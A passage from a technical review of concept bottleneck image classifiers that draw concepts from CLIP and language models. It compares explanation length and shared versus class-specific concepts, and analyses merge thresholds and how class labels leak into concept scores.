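In one example, two models explain a photograph of a bird by its yellow head or yellow plumage, while the method of Yan and colleagues relies most on "long, straight orange bill" (a contribution of 141) and "large, orange bill with a black tip" (100). The contributions of the concepts outside the top five add up to −257, so a user who reads only the top five misses much of the calculation. When Srivastava and colleagues cut the list to five phrases, the same five, including "Broad tail that is shorter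 than other pelican species", had to explain every bird.

They also kept only the five largest weights for each CUB class and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Changed predictions |
|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 98.34% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| Label-free model | 49.21% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |

This is good evidence against summarising a dense linear layer by its top five concepts, but weaker evidence against short lists, because LaBo's long list also fails the test. VLG-CBM passes because its training already limited it to an average of five weights per class.

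Crowd workers compared the top five concepts from VLG-CBM with those from another model on 200 images, with three workers per image. A score of 5 meant that VLG-CBM's explanation was much more reasonable, and 3 meant no difference. VLG-CBM averaged 3.38 against the short lists of Yan and colleagues, a modest but clear preference. It averaged 3.33 against the label-free model, which isn't limited to a short shared list. The two preferences were about equally strong, so list length probably isn't the main reason for them. VLG-CBM's use of an object detector may matter more.

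### Do people do better with fewer concepts?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of explanation length before this line of work began. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, they showed 125 crowd workers explanations of a scene classifier with different numbers of concepts. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts per image when there were eight and 56.8% when there were 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. With eight concepts, participants correctly predicted the classifier's output 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images instead. The results varied widely between participants, and the concepts came from annotated datasets rather than CLIP.

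No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how well people do with short and long concept lists from a vision-language bottleneck. *ConSim* (2025) varied the number of concepts from 3 to 500 but used language models in place of people, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can bypass the explanations.

Panousis and Marcos ran a study with people but didn't isolate the effect of list length. Fifty participants each saw the active concepts for 30 images and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. Participants' average confidence in a model correlated strongly with the share of its active concepts that were correct (0.94), and slightly more strongly with Clarity (0.97), the harmonic mean of that share, accuracy and sparsity (the share of concepts left inactive). Sparsity had no detectable effect of its own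 once the analysis included Clarity, but this doesn't show that list length is irrelevant, because Clarity already includes sparsity. Worryingly, participants tended to be less confident in the more accurate models.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured whether concepts improve people's decisions. They ran two studies with 705 participants in total and fixed the list at six concepts, partly because of the results of Ramaswamy and colleagues. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another told two sparrow species apart. The model was right on 80% of the items they saw. The table shows the participants' accuracy in percent.

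| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Predicted class and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

People who saw the concepts along with the predicted class did little better than people who saw only the class, and none of those overall differences was statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the predicted class, though people who choose to interact may be more motivated. There was no such gain for emails, where concepts like "time pressure" are more subjective.

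Participants mostly used the corrections as intended. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. But Bogani and colleagues had picked photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and they trained the concept scores on human annotations. A bottleneck that relies on CLIP's scores has neither advantage. Bogani and colleagues also note that tasks with more classes usually need more concepts, which could overload users, and they leave open whether the benefit would remain in such tasks.

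## Should each class have its own concepts, or should classes share them?

Suppose a language model proposes three concepts for each of four classes.

| Class | Proposed concepts |
|---|---|
| Deer | four legs, hooves, antlers |
| Horse | four legs, hooves, mane |
| Car | headlights, side mirrors, low roof |
| Truck | headlights, side mirrors, cargo bed |

LaBo selects concepts for each class separately. If it keeps three per class, the bottleneck has 12 entries, and four phrases appear twice. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues puts all the proposals into one shared pool and deletes near-duplicates, which leaves eight concepts. Yan and colleagues also use one pool but let the user choose how many concepts to keep. "Hooves", "antlers" and "cargo bed" would be enough to tell the classes apart here, because the car can be identified as the only class with none of them.

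Partial sharing keeps the eight concepts and records which classes each one describes. "Hooves" belongs to both the deer and the horse, while "antlers" is an exclusive concept because it belongs only to the deer.

### Separate lists and separate classifiers

Zhao and colleagues describe LaBo's pools as independent, whereas Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, call its concepts shared. They are describing different steps. LaBo selects concepts separately for each class, but its linear layer connects every class to every concept, so the output for "deer" can depend on "cargo bed".

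Zhang and colleagues' model, ALBM, removes these connections. If $C_y$ is the concept list of class $y$, the output for that class is

$$z_y = \sum_{i \in C_y} W_{y,i}\, s_i.$$

GPT-4o summarises LaBo's concepts as a set of attributes, such as size, beak and colour, and fills in any missing descriptions so that every class has one for each attribute. The set for CUB has 37 attributes, so each species has 37 descriptions and 37 weights. A person can see how the model scores one species without reading the 7,363 descriptions of the other species.

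Zhang and colleagues argue that a classifier with access to all concepts may recognise a tiger by the jungle around it. ALBM prevents this only if the tiger's own descriptions leave out the jungle, and they may not. For example, one of ALBM's three most heavily weighted descriptions for baby back ribs is about the coleslaw and baked beans served with them.

With 16 training images per class on part of CUB's species, ALBM reached 91.9% accuracy and LaBo 76.9%. On aircraft, LaBo did better, with 42.9% to ALBM's 38.7%. ALBM also trains extra inputs to the image encoder, one per attribute, which raised its average accuracy on nine datasets from 74.0% to 77.2%. The comparison with LaBo therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separating the classes.

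Separate lists also make it easy to add a class, because the existing lists stay the same. ALBM sets a new class's weights to an average of the existing classes' weights, with more similar class names counting more. On ImageNet, accuracy was 73.9% for new classes and 75.0% for trained ones. On CUB, it was only 27.8% for new species.

### What sharing saves and what it risks

Separate lists guarantee that every class has some concepts, whereas a short shared list can leave some classes with none. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the 50 top-ranked concepts for CUB left more than half of the images without an applicable concept.

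Giving each class its own concepts leads to repetition. ALBM's size descriptions for the black-footed albatross and the Laysan albatross both begin "medium to large seabird with a wingspan". Such duplicates lengthen the list and can distort predictions. Suppose the deer's list contains "hooves" and the horse's list "hoofed feet", and a photograph of a deer scores 0.25 on the first phrase and 0.26 on the second. If both weights are 1, the horse gains 0.01 on the deer purely because of the wording. With one shared concept and equal weights, hooves would not affect the choice between the two animals.

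Shared concepts also let a reader compare similar classes directly. Oikarinen and colleagues diagram the weights for "orange" and "lemon" on the same ImageNet concepts, which shows what the model uses to tell the two fruits apart. If each class had its own list, the reader would first have to work out which phrases mean the same thing.

If classes share concepts, a class may use some that have nothing to do with it. In Wang and Paschke's example, an ordinary bottleneck's nine most active concepts for a cat in CIFAR-10 included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

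### How Partially Shared CBM merges concepts

Zhao and colleagues presented Partially Shared CBM at the AAAI conference in 2026. For each class, the method gives GPT-4o the class name and four training images, which are usually chosen to look different from one another. It asks for visible features twice and combines the answers. Each concept starts with a record of the class or classes that produced it. The method then shortens the list in three steps:

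1. **Filtering.** It computes the CLIP score of every training image on every concept. It keeps a concept if the average of its four highest scores on images of its class exceeds 0.20.
2. **Merging.** It compares every pair of concepts by their scores across all images. It finds the concept with the most near-matches, puts it on the final list, and deletes the near-matches. It repeats this until no concepts are left to process. Each concept on the final list inherits all the classes of the concepts it replaces.
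3. **Capping.** It keeps only the top few exclusive concepts of each class. The cap doesn't apply to shared concepts.

In the example, "hooves" from the deer and "hoofed feet" from the horse would become one concept shared by both. In Zhao and colleagues' map of the result on CIFAR-10, deer and horses share hooves and a long neck, cars and trucks share headlights and side mirrors, and only birds have a beak.

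The method next trains a concept layer on yes-or-no labels that depend on these class assignments, and then a sparse linear layer. Zhao and colleagues write that partial sharing avoids interference from irrelevant concepts. But their linear layer can still give any class a weight on any concept, so the output for "deer" can depend on "cargo bed" here too.

Raising the filter's threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 barely shortened the average list, from 548 to 545 concepts, but increased average accuracy from 76.20% to 78.35%. The improvement probably comes from the training labels, which use the same threshold. At 0.30, only 145 concepts remained, and accuracy fell to 57.55%.

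### Why the merge threshold is so close to 1

To compare concepts $i$ and $j$, the merging step puts each one's scores on all the training images into a vector, $a_i$ and $a_j$, and computes the cosine

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert a_j \rVert}.$$

It merges two concepts if $Q_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold. Zhao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.9996, 0.9997, 0.9998 and 0.9999. Two concepts can exceed these without being nearly identical, because even unrelated concepts have values close to 1. The next table shows why unrelated concepts score so high, using invented scores for one photograph of each class.

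| Concept | Deer | Horse | Car | Truck | Cosine with "hooves" | Correlation with "hooves" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooves | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| hoofed feet | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.99977 | 0.97 |
| antlers | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.99709 | 0.58 |
| headlights | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98499 | −1 |

"Headlights" scores high exactly where "hooves" scores low, yet the cosine between their score vectors is 0.985 because all the scores are positive and similar in size. CLIP's scores are typically like this. *CLIPScore* (2021), which presents a method for rating image captions, found no negative cosines in four collections of captioned images. The method multiplies CLIP's cosines by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1.

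If two concepts have the same mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and their scores have correlation $r$, then

$$Q = 1 - (1 - r)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The fraction is tiny because CLIP scores vary little relative to their mean. For $\mu = 0.23$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the fraction is 0.0075, so two uncorrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.9925. The cosines of synonyms and unrelated phrases therefore differ by less than 0.01.

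The formula also reveals a weakness. The table gives the correlation that two concepts with a mean of 0.23 need in order to merge.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Threshold 0.9996 | Threshold 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.947 | 0.987 |
| 0.01 | 0.788 | 0.947 |
| 0.004 | −0.323 | 0.669 |

Phrases whose scores barely vary can therefore merge at 0.9996 even if they are unrelated. Subtracting each concept's mean score first would avoid this, because the cosine would then equal the correlation and a threshold would mean the same thing for every pair. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* similarly centres the embeddings themselves, which reduced the average similarity among images and among texts from about 0.3 to zero.

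Even a correct correlation wouldn't show that two concepts mean the same thing. Headlights and side mirrors are different parts of a car, but their scores may rise and fall together because they appear in many of the same photographs. The threshold has to be loose enough to merge synonyms but strict enough to keep such pairs separate.

### How the list grows with the number of classes

With separate lists, K = N × k, so doubling the number of classes doubles the list. One pool can grow more slowly because new classes reuse existing concepts, and in Yan and colleagues' method K doesn't depend on N at all. With partial sharing,

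$$K = K_{\text{shared}} + \sum_y e_y \;\le\; K_{\text{shared}} + cN,$$

where $e_y$ is the number of exclusive concepts of class $y$ and $c$ is the cap.

Here are the list lengths on four datasets. The last row is estimated from published accuracies and Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA) scores, which combine accuracy and list length. The estimates for all 11 datasets average 545, the same as the published average.

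| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo, 50 per class | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| ALBM | 110 | 2,100 | 7,400 | 55,000 |
| Label-free model | 128 | 824 | 211 | 4,505 |
| Partially Shared CBM | 60 | 580 | 500 | 2,400 |

Oikarinen and colleagues say that the length of their concept list is roughly proportional to the number of classes, even after they remove duplicates. CUB is an exception because they used only one of their three prompts for it.

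Partially Shared CBM's concept list also grows with the number of classes, and the cap largely determines how fast. The cap is 5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the lists have about six concepts per class, and 1 for CUB and ImageNet, where they have about 2.5. On CIFAR-100, up to 500 of the 580 concepts can be exclusive to one class, so most of the list may not be shared. The CIFAR-10 map with hooves and headlights comes from a version with a cap of 1, so it may show more sharing than the model with the reported accuracy has.

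### Results on 11 datasets

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with eight other bottlenecks, all using the same CLIP image encoders. With the ResNet-50 encoder, they report that their model averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, while LaBo averaged 72.8% with 7,900 and VLG-CBM averaged 75.2% with 732. But several of the published averages don't match the paper's own results for individual datasets, so the table includes both the published averages and averages recalculated from those results.

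| Model | Average concepts, ResNet-50 | Published accuracy, ResNet-50 | Recalculated accuracy, ResNet-50 | Published accuracy, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 718 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 83.0 |
| Yan and colleagues | 873 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 72.8 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Partially Shared CBM | 545 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 87.4 |

After recalculation, Partially Shared CBM leads LaBo by 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. It is still the most accurate bottleneck on every dataset with ResNet-50, and it uses less than a tenth as many concepts as LaBo. With the stronger ViT-L/14 encoder, its lead over LaBo shrinks to 1.8 points.

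These results show that a model with a few concepts per class can outperform one with 50 per class, but sharing may not be the reason, because the models also differ in other ways. LaBo uses CLIP's raw scores, while Partially Shared CBM trains a concept layer for the task. Partially Shared CBM also gets its concepts from a newer language model that was given example images, whereas LaBo gets its concepts from GPT-3, which was given only class names.

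VLG-CBM (Srivastava et al.) is a closer comparison because it also collects candidate concepts for each class, trains a concept layer on yes-or-no labels, and adds a sparse linear layer. Partially Shared CBM's recalculated lead over VLG-CBM is 2.6 points, but the two models use different language models and label the training images differently. VLG-CBM labels them with an object detector, while Partially Shared CBM uses CLIP scores.

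The linear probe gives another reason for caution. It averages 76.3% with ResNet-50, 2 points less than Partially Shared CBM. Concept scores computed from an embedding can't contain more information than the embedding, so the improvement must come from how the model is trained. One possible source is the CLIP model that Zhao and colleagues use to label the training images, which is ViT-B/16 even when the classifier uses ResNet-50.

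The comparison also provides little evidence about short shared lists. Zhao and colleagues ran Yan and colleagues' method with five concepts per class, or 1,000 in total for CUB, although the method is mainly meant to classify with a few dozen.

### Changing only the sharing

Zhao and colleagues ran a better test, comparing separate, fully shared and partially shared concepts within their own framework. The partially shared version had the highest accuracy and CEA. This is the strongest evidence for partial sharing, because the language model, image encoder and type of classifier stay the same. The comparison doesn't isolate sharing perfectly, since changing a concept's class assignments also changes the labels that train the concept layer.

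They also varied the cap on exclusive concepts per class from 0 to 8. Accuracy rose sharply when the cap went from zero to one and levelled off beyond two. The deer and the horse show why one exclusive concept could matter so much. Without any, both classes have only "four legs" and "hooves", and the classifier has to rely on small differences in those scores. Adding "antlers" and "mane" lets it tell them apart directly, and a second exclusive concept for each would add less.

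But raising the cap also makes the list longer, and on CUB, going from zero to one can add as many as 200 concepts. The experiment would need a control with the same number of additional shared concepts to show that exclusivity is what helps.

Some datasets may not need exclusive concepts. For Flowers-102 with ViT-L/14, Zhao and colleagues set the cap on exclusive concepts to zero, and the model reached 99.5% accuracy with roughly 190 shared concepts. With ResNet-50, however, they used a cap of five on six of the 11 datasets, even though accuracy generally levels off beyond a cap of two and CEA is highest at one.

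### Which classes should share?

Partially Shared CBM chooses which classes share a concept based on similar score patterns. Wang and Paschke's tree model instead groups classes by their average image embeddings, so cats and dogs share concepts that matter little for recognising trucks.

With the same candidate pool and total number of concepts as LaBo, the tree was between 0.02 points less accurate and 1.3 points more accurate on five datasets. Separating animals from vehicles therefore barely reduced accuracy, though the tree also had the advantage of a different selection rule.

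How the classes were grouped made a larger difference. When Wang and Paschke grouped them at random, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, from 65.8% to 60.4% on CUB, and from 71.2% to 60.4% on TinyImageNet. Sharing concepts seems to work better among similar classes, but a random tree also makes each branching decision harder, because the classifier has to separate groups whose classes have no visible feature in common.

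## Do class-specific concepts encode the label?

An exclusive concept is most useful to a classifier when it fits every image of its class and no others. Such a concept carries the same information as the class name, so a bottleneck full of them could amount to an ordinary classifier with a descriptive phrase attached to each class. Explaining the label "horse" by the concept "has a mane" would then mean only that the image looks like a horse.

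Class information can enter a bottleneck through the wording of the concepts, the rule that selects them, the starting weights of the linear layer, or the labels used to train the concept scores. The last route is the most serious, but it affects only models that train their own concept layer.

### Wording that gives away the class

LaBo removes class names with a string search, so it can miss other phrases that identify the class. For the Cape May warbler, one of the species in CUB, it would miss "Setophaga tigrina", the bird's scientific name, and "named after a town in New Jersey". CLIP probably can't connect the town with the bird's appearance. But it was trained on internet captions, some of which use scientific names, so "Setophaga tigrina" could work almost as well as the English name. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues would catch some of these phrases, because it compares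 text embeddings rather than spelling.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a much stricter filter. Their pool is the 20,000 most common English words. For the class "tiger shark", the filter deletes

- the class name and the words in it, "tiger" and "shark";
- synonyms of the name;
- the broader classes it belongs to, such as "fish" and "animal";
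- other species in the same category.

With this filter, a bottleneck built on the vision network ResNet-50 reaches 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network. The small loss doesn't show that the remaining words describe the classes well. The model computes its class outputs as

$$z = U\,C^{\top} C\,\tilde{f},$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the image embedding after a small network has mapped it into the space of a text encoder, the rows of $C$ are the concept embeddings, and the rows of $U$ are the embeddings of the class names. The weight between a class and a concept is therefore the similarity between their texts. If $C^{\top}C$ were the identity matrix, the concepts would drop out and the model would compare the image directly with the class names. With 20,000 words, the scores can also preserve the whole embedding, as random words do on a long list. The filter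 keeps class names out of the explanations, but it can't remove the class from the scores.

It also deletes some legitimate concepts. "Fish" is a true and visible description of a tiger shark, and it fits many other ImageNet classes. Oikarinen and colleagues even ask GPT-3 for such superclasses. Whether a superclass identifies the class depends on the dataset. "Amphibian" identifies the frog on CIFAR-10, because the other nine classes include no amphibians, but in a dataset of 50 frog species it would apply to every class.

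### Selection and starting weights

LaBo's discriminability score is higher for a phrase whose CLIP scores are concentrated on one class, whether the phrase describes the class or only names it. If a scientific name averages 0.34 for its own class and 0.22 for each of two others, its shifted discriminability score is 0.023, over three times the 0.0068 for "black cap" in the earlier example.

The reward is much weaker with many classes. With 200 species, the same averages give the scientific name a score of 0.00063, less than a tenth of the score calculated earlier for a trait that half the species share. On CUB, the formula may therefore favour disguised names less than its purpose suggests. The Lasso does not favour broad traits in this way and would probably keep a disguised name, because it keeps whatever predicts the class.

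Class assignments also affect LaBo's linear layer. Yang and colleagues start training with a higher weight between each class and the concepts selected for it. If every class has the same number of concepts and no concept belongs to two classes, the output for class $y$ before training has the form

$$z_y = a \sum_{i} s_i + b \sum_{i \in C_y} s_i,$$

where $C_y$ is the concept list of class $y$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that are the same for all classes. The first sum is also the same for all classes, so LaBo initially chooses the class whose own concepts have the highest average score.

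These weights record which class GPT-3 was describing but contain no information about the image. If the horse and deer lists were swapped, the starting weights would favour the wrong animal whenever the phrases described the animals correctly. Crowd workers also rated LaBo's top concepts as more factual when it used the starting weights. This route therefore seems mostly harmless, provided the phrases are good.

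### Training labels that depend on the true class

LaBo uses CLIP's scores as they are. Training a concept layer requires concept labels for each training image, and two models that train one use the image's class to assign those labels.

For VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues run the object detector Grounding DINO on each training image to look for the concepts that a language model proposed for the image's true class. A concept gets the label 1 if the detector finds it with enough confidence. Every other concept gets 0, including those the detector never looked for.

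Zhao and colleagues warn that separate concept pools can cause leakage, but their Partially Shared CBM has a similar labelling rule. A concept's label is 1 only if the image's true class is among the concept's classes and the CLIP score exceeds 0.20.

Let $Y_j$ be the set of classes to which concept $j$ belongs, and let $d_j(x)$ be 1 if the detector or the CLIP threshold finds the concept in image $x$. Both rules then give the label

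$$\ell_j(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \in Y_j \text{ and } d_j(x) = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An exclusive concept belongs to a single class, so a label of 1 means that the image is of that class. Both models train the concept layer with binary cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability of a 1. For an image with embedding $v$ and a concept exclusive to class A, the ideal prediction is

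$$P(\ell_j = 1 \mid v) = P(y = A \mid v)\; P(d_j = 1 \mid v,\, y = A).$$

The first factor is the output of a class predictor, and the second is the probability of finding the concept in an image of class A. If the detector finds the concept in every image of the class, the second factor is 1, and the ideal concept score is the probability of the class. If the concept is visible in only some of the images, the score also has to reflect whether it is visible. The concept layer is therefore partly a class predictor and partly a concept detector.

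In this example, a language model has proposed one exclusive concept for each of three classes: antlers for deer, a mane for horses and hooves for zebras. All three concepts are clearly visible wherever the animal has them, and the detector makes no mistakes. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Photograph | Antlers, mane, hooves: really visible | Antlers, mane, hooves: training labels |
|---|---|---|
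| Deer | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Horse | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Zebra | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The horse and the zebra have the same visible traits. If the three classes are equally common, a classifier that knew exactly which traits were visible could only guess between these two animals, so its overall accuracy would be at most 67%. However, the concept layer's training labels differ for every class, so a layer that learned them perfectly would allow 100% accuracy, with explanations such as "it is a zebra because it has hooves".

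The error arises because the labelling rule treats a concept missing from a class's list as absent from its images. The zebra's mane gets the label 0 only because the language model's list omits it. Any short list of features leaves out true ones, so such errors are probably common among similar classes.

The test accuracy of such a model is still valid, because the model doesn't use the labels of the test images. But its predictions are harder to explain and correct. For example, if a user sees a zebra's mane and changes the score for "mane" from 0 to 1, the output for "horse" rises to match the output for "zebra".

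When classes share a concept, its label gives less information about the class. If "mane" belongs to both the horse and the zebra, a positive label for "mane" narrows the class down to those two. But Partially Shared CBM also keeps concepts that belong to only one class, and these may make up most of its list on CIFAR-100.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the CLIP threshold suggest how much the class assignments contribute. At a threshold of 0.10, which CLIP's scores nearly always exceed, the concept labels depend almost entirely on the class. The model's average accuracy at that threshold was within 0.1 percentage points of the linear probe's. This would be expected if the concept layer had become a class predictor, though the match could be a coincidence.

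### How this differs from leakage through continuous scores

A concept score can also reveal the class through its exact value, even when the concept comes from a pool shared by all classes and its training labels are all correct. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates this with artificial data in which the true yes-or-no concepts are unrelated to the class, but images of one class are more often ambiguous. A score near the middle of the range therefore suggests that class.

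Leakage through concept scores and incorrect training labels need different remedies. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes much of the information in the exact values, but a "mane" score trained only on horses still indicates "horse" after rounding. Checking every image for every concept would correct the training labels, but the continuous scores could still leak information about the class.

Rounding may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared bottlenecks that pass on probabilities with bottlenecks that pass on yes-or-no values. Accuracy was 67.5% with probabilities and 67.3% with yes-or-no values on CUB, and 39.3% and 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was low on CIFAR-100 because the models used a small image encoder there.

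### Measuring leakage against true concepts

The most direct definition of leakage compares the model's concept scores $\hat{c}$ with the true concept values $c$. Both *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

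where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the class. This is the information that the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the animal example, the true concepts leave two candidates for two thirds of the photographs, so the remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.46$ nats. Perfectly learned training labels reduce it to 0, so the leakage is 0.46 nats.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate this quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their losses. They tested the method mainly on artificial data with a known amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the leakage decreased, but some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The method also needs images annotated with the true concepts, and most concepts generated by language models don't have these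 annotations.

Comparing concepts one at a time is less reliable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how much more information each concept's score carries about the class than its true value does, then averages over the concepts. In the animal example, the true value of "mane" separates deer from the other two animals, but the trained score separates horses from the other two. Both carry 0.64 nats about the class, so this measure would find no leakage in "mane" even though the score does not correctly indicate whether an animal has one.

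A low value can also mean that the model bypasses its concepts. An energy-based bottleneck had a leakage of 0.0017 on this measure, compared with 0.0523 for a standard one, because it predicted the class from the image instead of the concepts.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, applied a measure called LEAK to several of the models discussed here. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For the first $\ell$ concepts, they train one linear classifier on the model's scores and another on the true values, and record the F1 score of each. Then

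$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{KZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \max\big(F_{\ell}^{\text{scores}} - F_{\ell}^{\text{true}},\, 0\big),$$

where $Z$ is 1 minus the average of the $F_{\ell}^{\text{true}}$, which makes the maximum 1. If concepts that should be nearly irrelevant predict the class well, LEAK is high.

The three tasks were to find a red pill-shaped object in computer-drawn scenes (Shapes3D), to predict the gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes (CelebA), and to identify birds (CUB).

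| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck trained on human annotations | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free model | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

No model leaks least on every task. VLG-CBM leaks least on Shapes3D and most on CelebA. Its low leakage on Shapes3D is hardly a success, because its F1 there was only 0.52, so its scores contained little information about the class to begin with.

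The low values on CUB may also be misleading. If the true attributes are the usual ones, which are the same for all birds of a species, together they identify nearly every species. The model's scores can then add almost no information about the species, even if its concept layer only predicts the class. Even the bottleneck trained on human annotations learned from labels determined by the class, although the annotators did at least consider every attribute for every species.

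Debole and colleagues also gave all the models the same expert vocabulary for each dataset. This made the comparison fairer, but it means the results don't measure the effect of class-specific pools.

### Shuffling the concepts and revealing the truth

Park's two tests are from November 2026. His own model, Latent Class CBM, sorts images into groups with typical combinations of concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates the others. The model passes yes-or-no concept values to its linear layer.

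In the first test, Park randomly reassigned the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. These are the accuracies on that dataset.

| Model | Correct concept labels | Shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Class CBM | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 62.0% | 1.0% |
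| Stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| Label-free model | 64.8% | 65.3% |

Shuffling makes no real difference to the label-free model, which shows that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on its concept labels. With 892 concepts, its layer has more scores than most CLIP embeddings have dimensions, so even arbitrary scores can preserve the embedding. But Park had to switch off the model's filter for concepts that the layer fails to reproduce. In normal use, the filter would have exposed the problem by deleting every shuffled concept.

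The second test replaces a model's concept scores with the true values. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Park revealed the 143 concepts in random order.

| Model | None revealed | 10 revealed | 50 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Class CBM | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Label-free model | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

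Giving the label-free model true concept values makes it worse, which suggests that its linear layer uses something other than the presence or absence of the concepts. Part of the drop may occur because the test inputs are unlike anything in the layer's training data. The layer learned from continuous scores, but the test replaces each score with one of two averages, one for images with the concept and one for images without it. The "true" values are also CLIP's judgements rather than a person's.

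Shuffling would not expose class-dependent training labels, because it breaks the link between the concept labels and the class. In the animal example, the accuracy of a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts would fall to chance (33%) after shuffling, so the bottleneck would pass the test even though "hooves" means "zebra". Revealing the true values would expose the problem. If each class's output is the score of its exclusive concept, every photograph then produces a tie between two classes, such as "deer" and "zebra" when both antlers and hooves are present, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

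A more specific test would be to swap the concept pools, searching the horse photographs for the zebra's concepts and the zebra photographs for the horse's, and then retrain the model. If accuracy stayed the same, it would be coming from the class assignments rather than the visible features. For LaBo, a swap would change only the starting weights, because the complete list of concepts would stay the same.

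Neither Park's tests nor LEAK includes such a swap. The closest result comes from Roth and colleagues, who found that zero-shot accuracy dropped when they swapped GPT-3's descriptions between classes. However, their experiment had no trained concept layer that could have learned the classes.

### When is a class-specific concept real evidence?

A concept can identify a single class and still be a legitimate explanation. If deer are the only animals in a dataset with antlers, antlers are the right reason to answer "deer", and a person would give the same reason. A rule against all such concepts would remove some of the best explanations.

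In a related argument, Stammer and colleagues say that using a broad concept is not a shortcut if that concept really is what separates the classes. For instance, noticing a toothed chain is enough to tell chainsaws from golf balls, and a more detailed description would add nothing.

This argument concerns how much detail an explanation needs, and doesn't establish that the score for "toothed chain" responds to toothed chains. For tasks with many classes, AnyBottle can begin with one class-specific feature per class. It names features only after selecting them, so a feature that responds to everything about chainsaws could be named after one part. Stammer and colleagues note, though, that single-number scores limit how much each concept can leak.

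To judge whether a concept encodes the label, it is useful to ask if someone could recognise it without knowing the class. A person who has never heard of deer can still mark the antlers in a photograph. But "Setophaga tigrina" is a species name, so marking it requires identifying the bird first, and "tail shorter than in other pelicans" requires knowing that the bird is a pelican.

The concept should also be scored in the same way for images of all classes. For "mane", comparing zebras with visible manes to horses with hidden manes tests this. The zebras should score higher if the score depends on whether a mane is visible, but the horses will score higher if it depends on the class.

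Checking all 1.28 million ImageNet training images this way against a list of 4,500 concepts would take 5.8 billion checks, compared with about 13 million if each image were checked only for ten concepts of its own class. But an audit needs only a sample, and a few dozen well-chosen photographs could be enough to settle the question for one concept.

Another check is to test the scores on new classes. A score that detects manes should be high for a lion even if the training data contained no lions, while one that actually detects horses need not be. CLIP's raw scores have an advantage here because they don't depend on which classes are in the dataset, although they may be inaccurate for other reasons.

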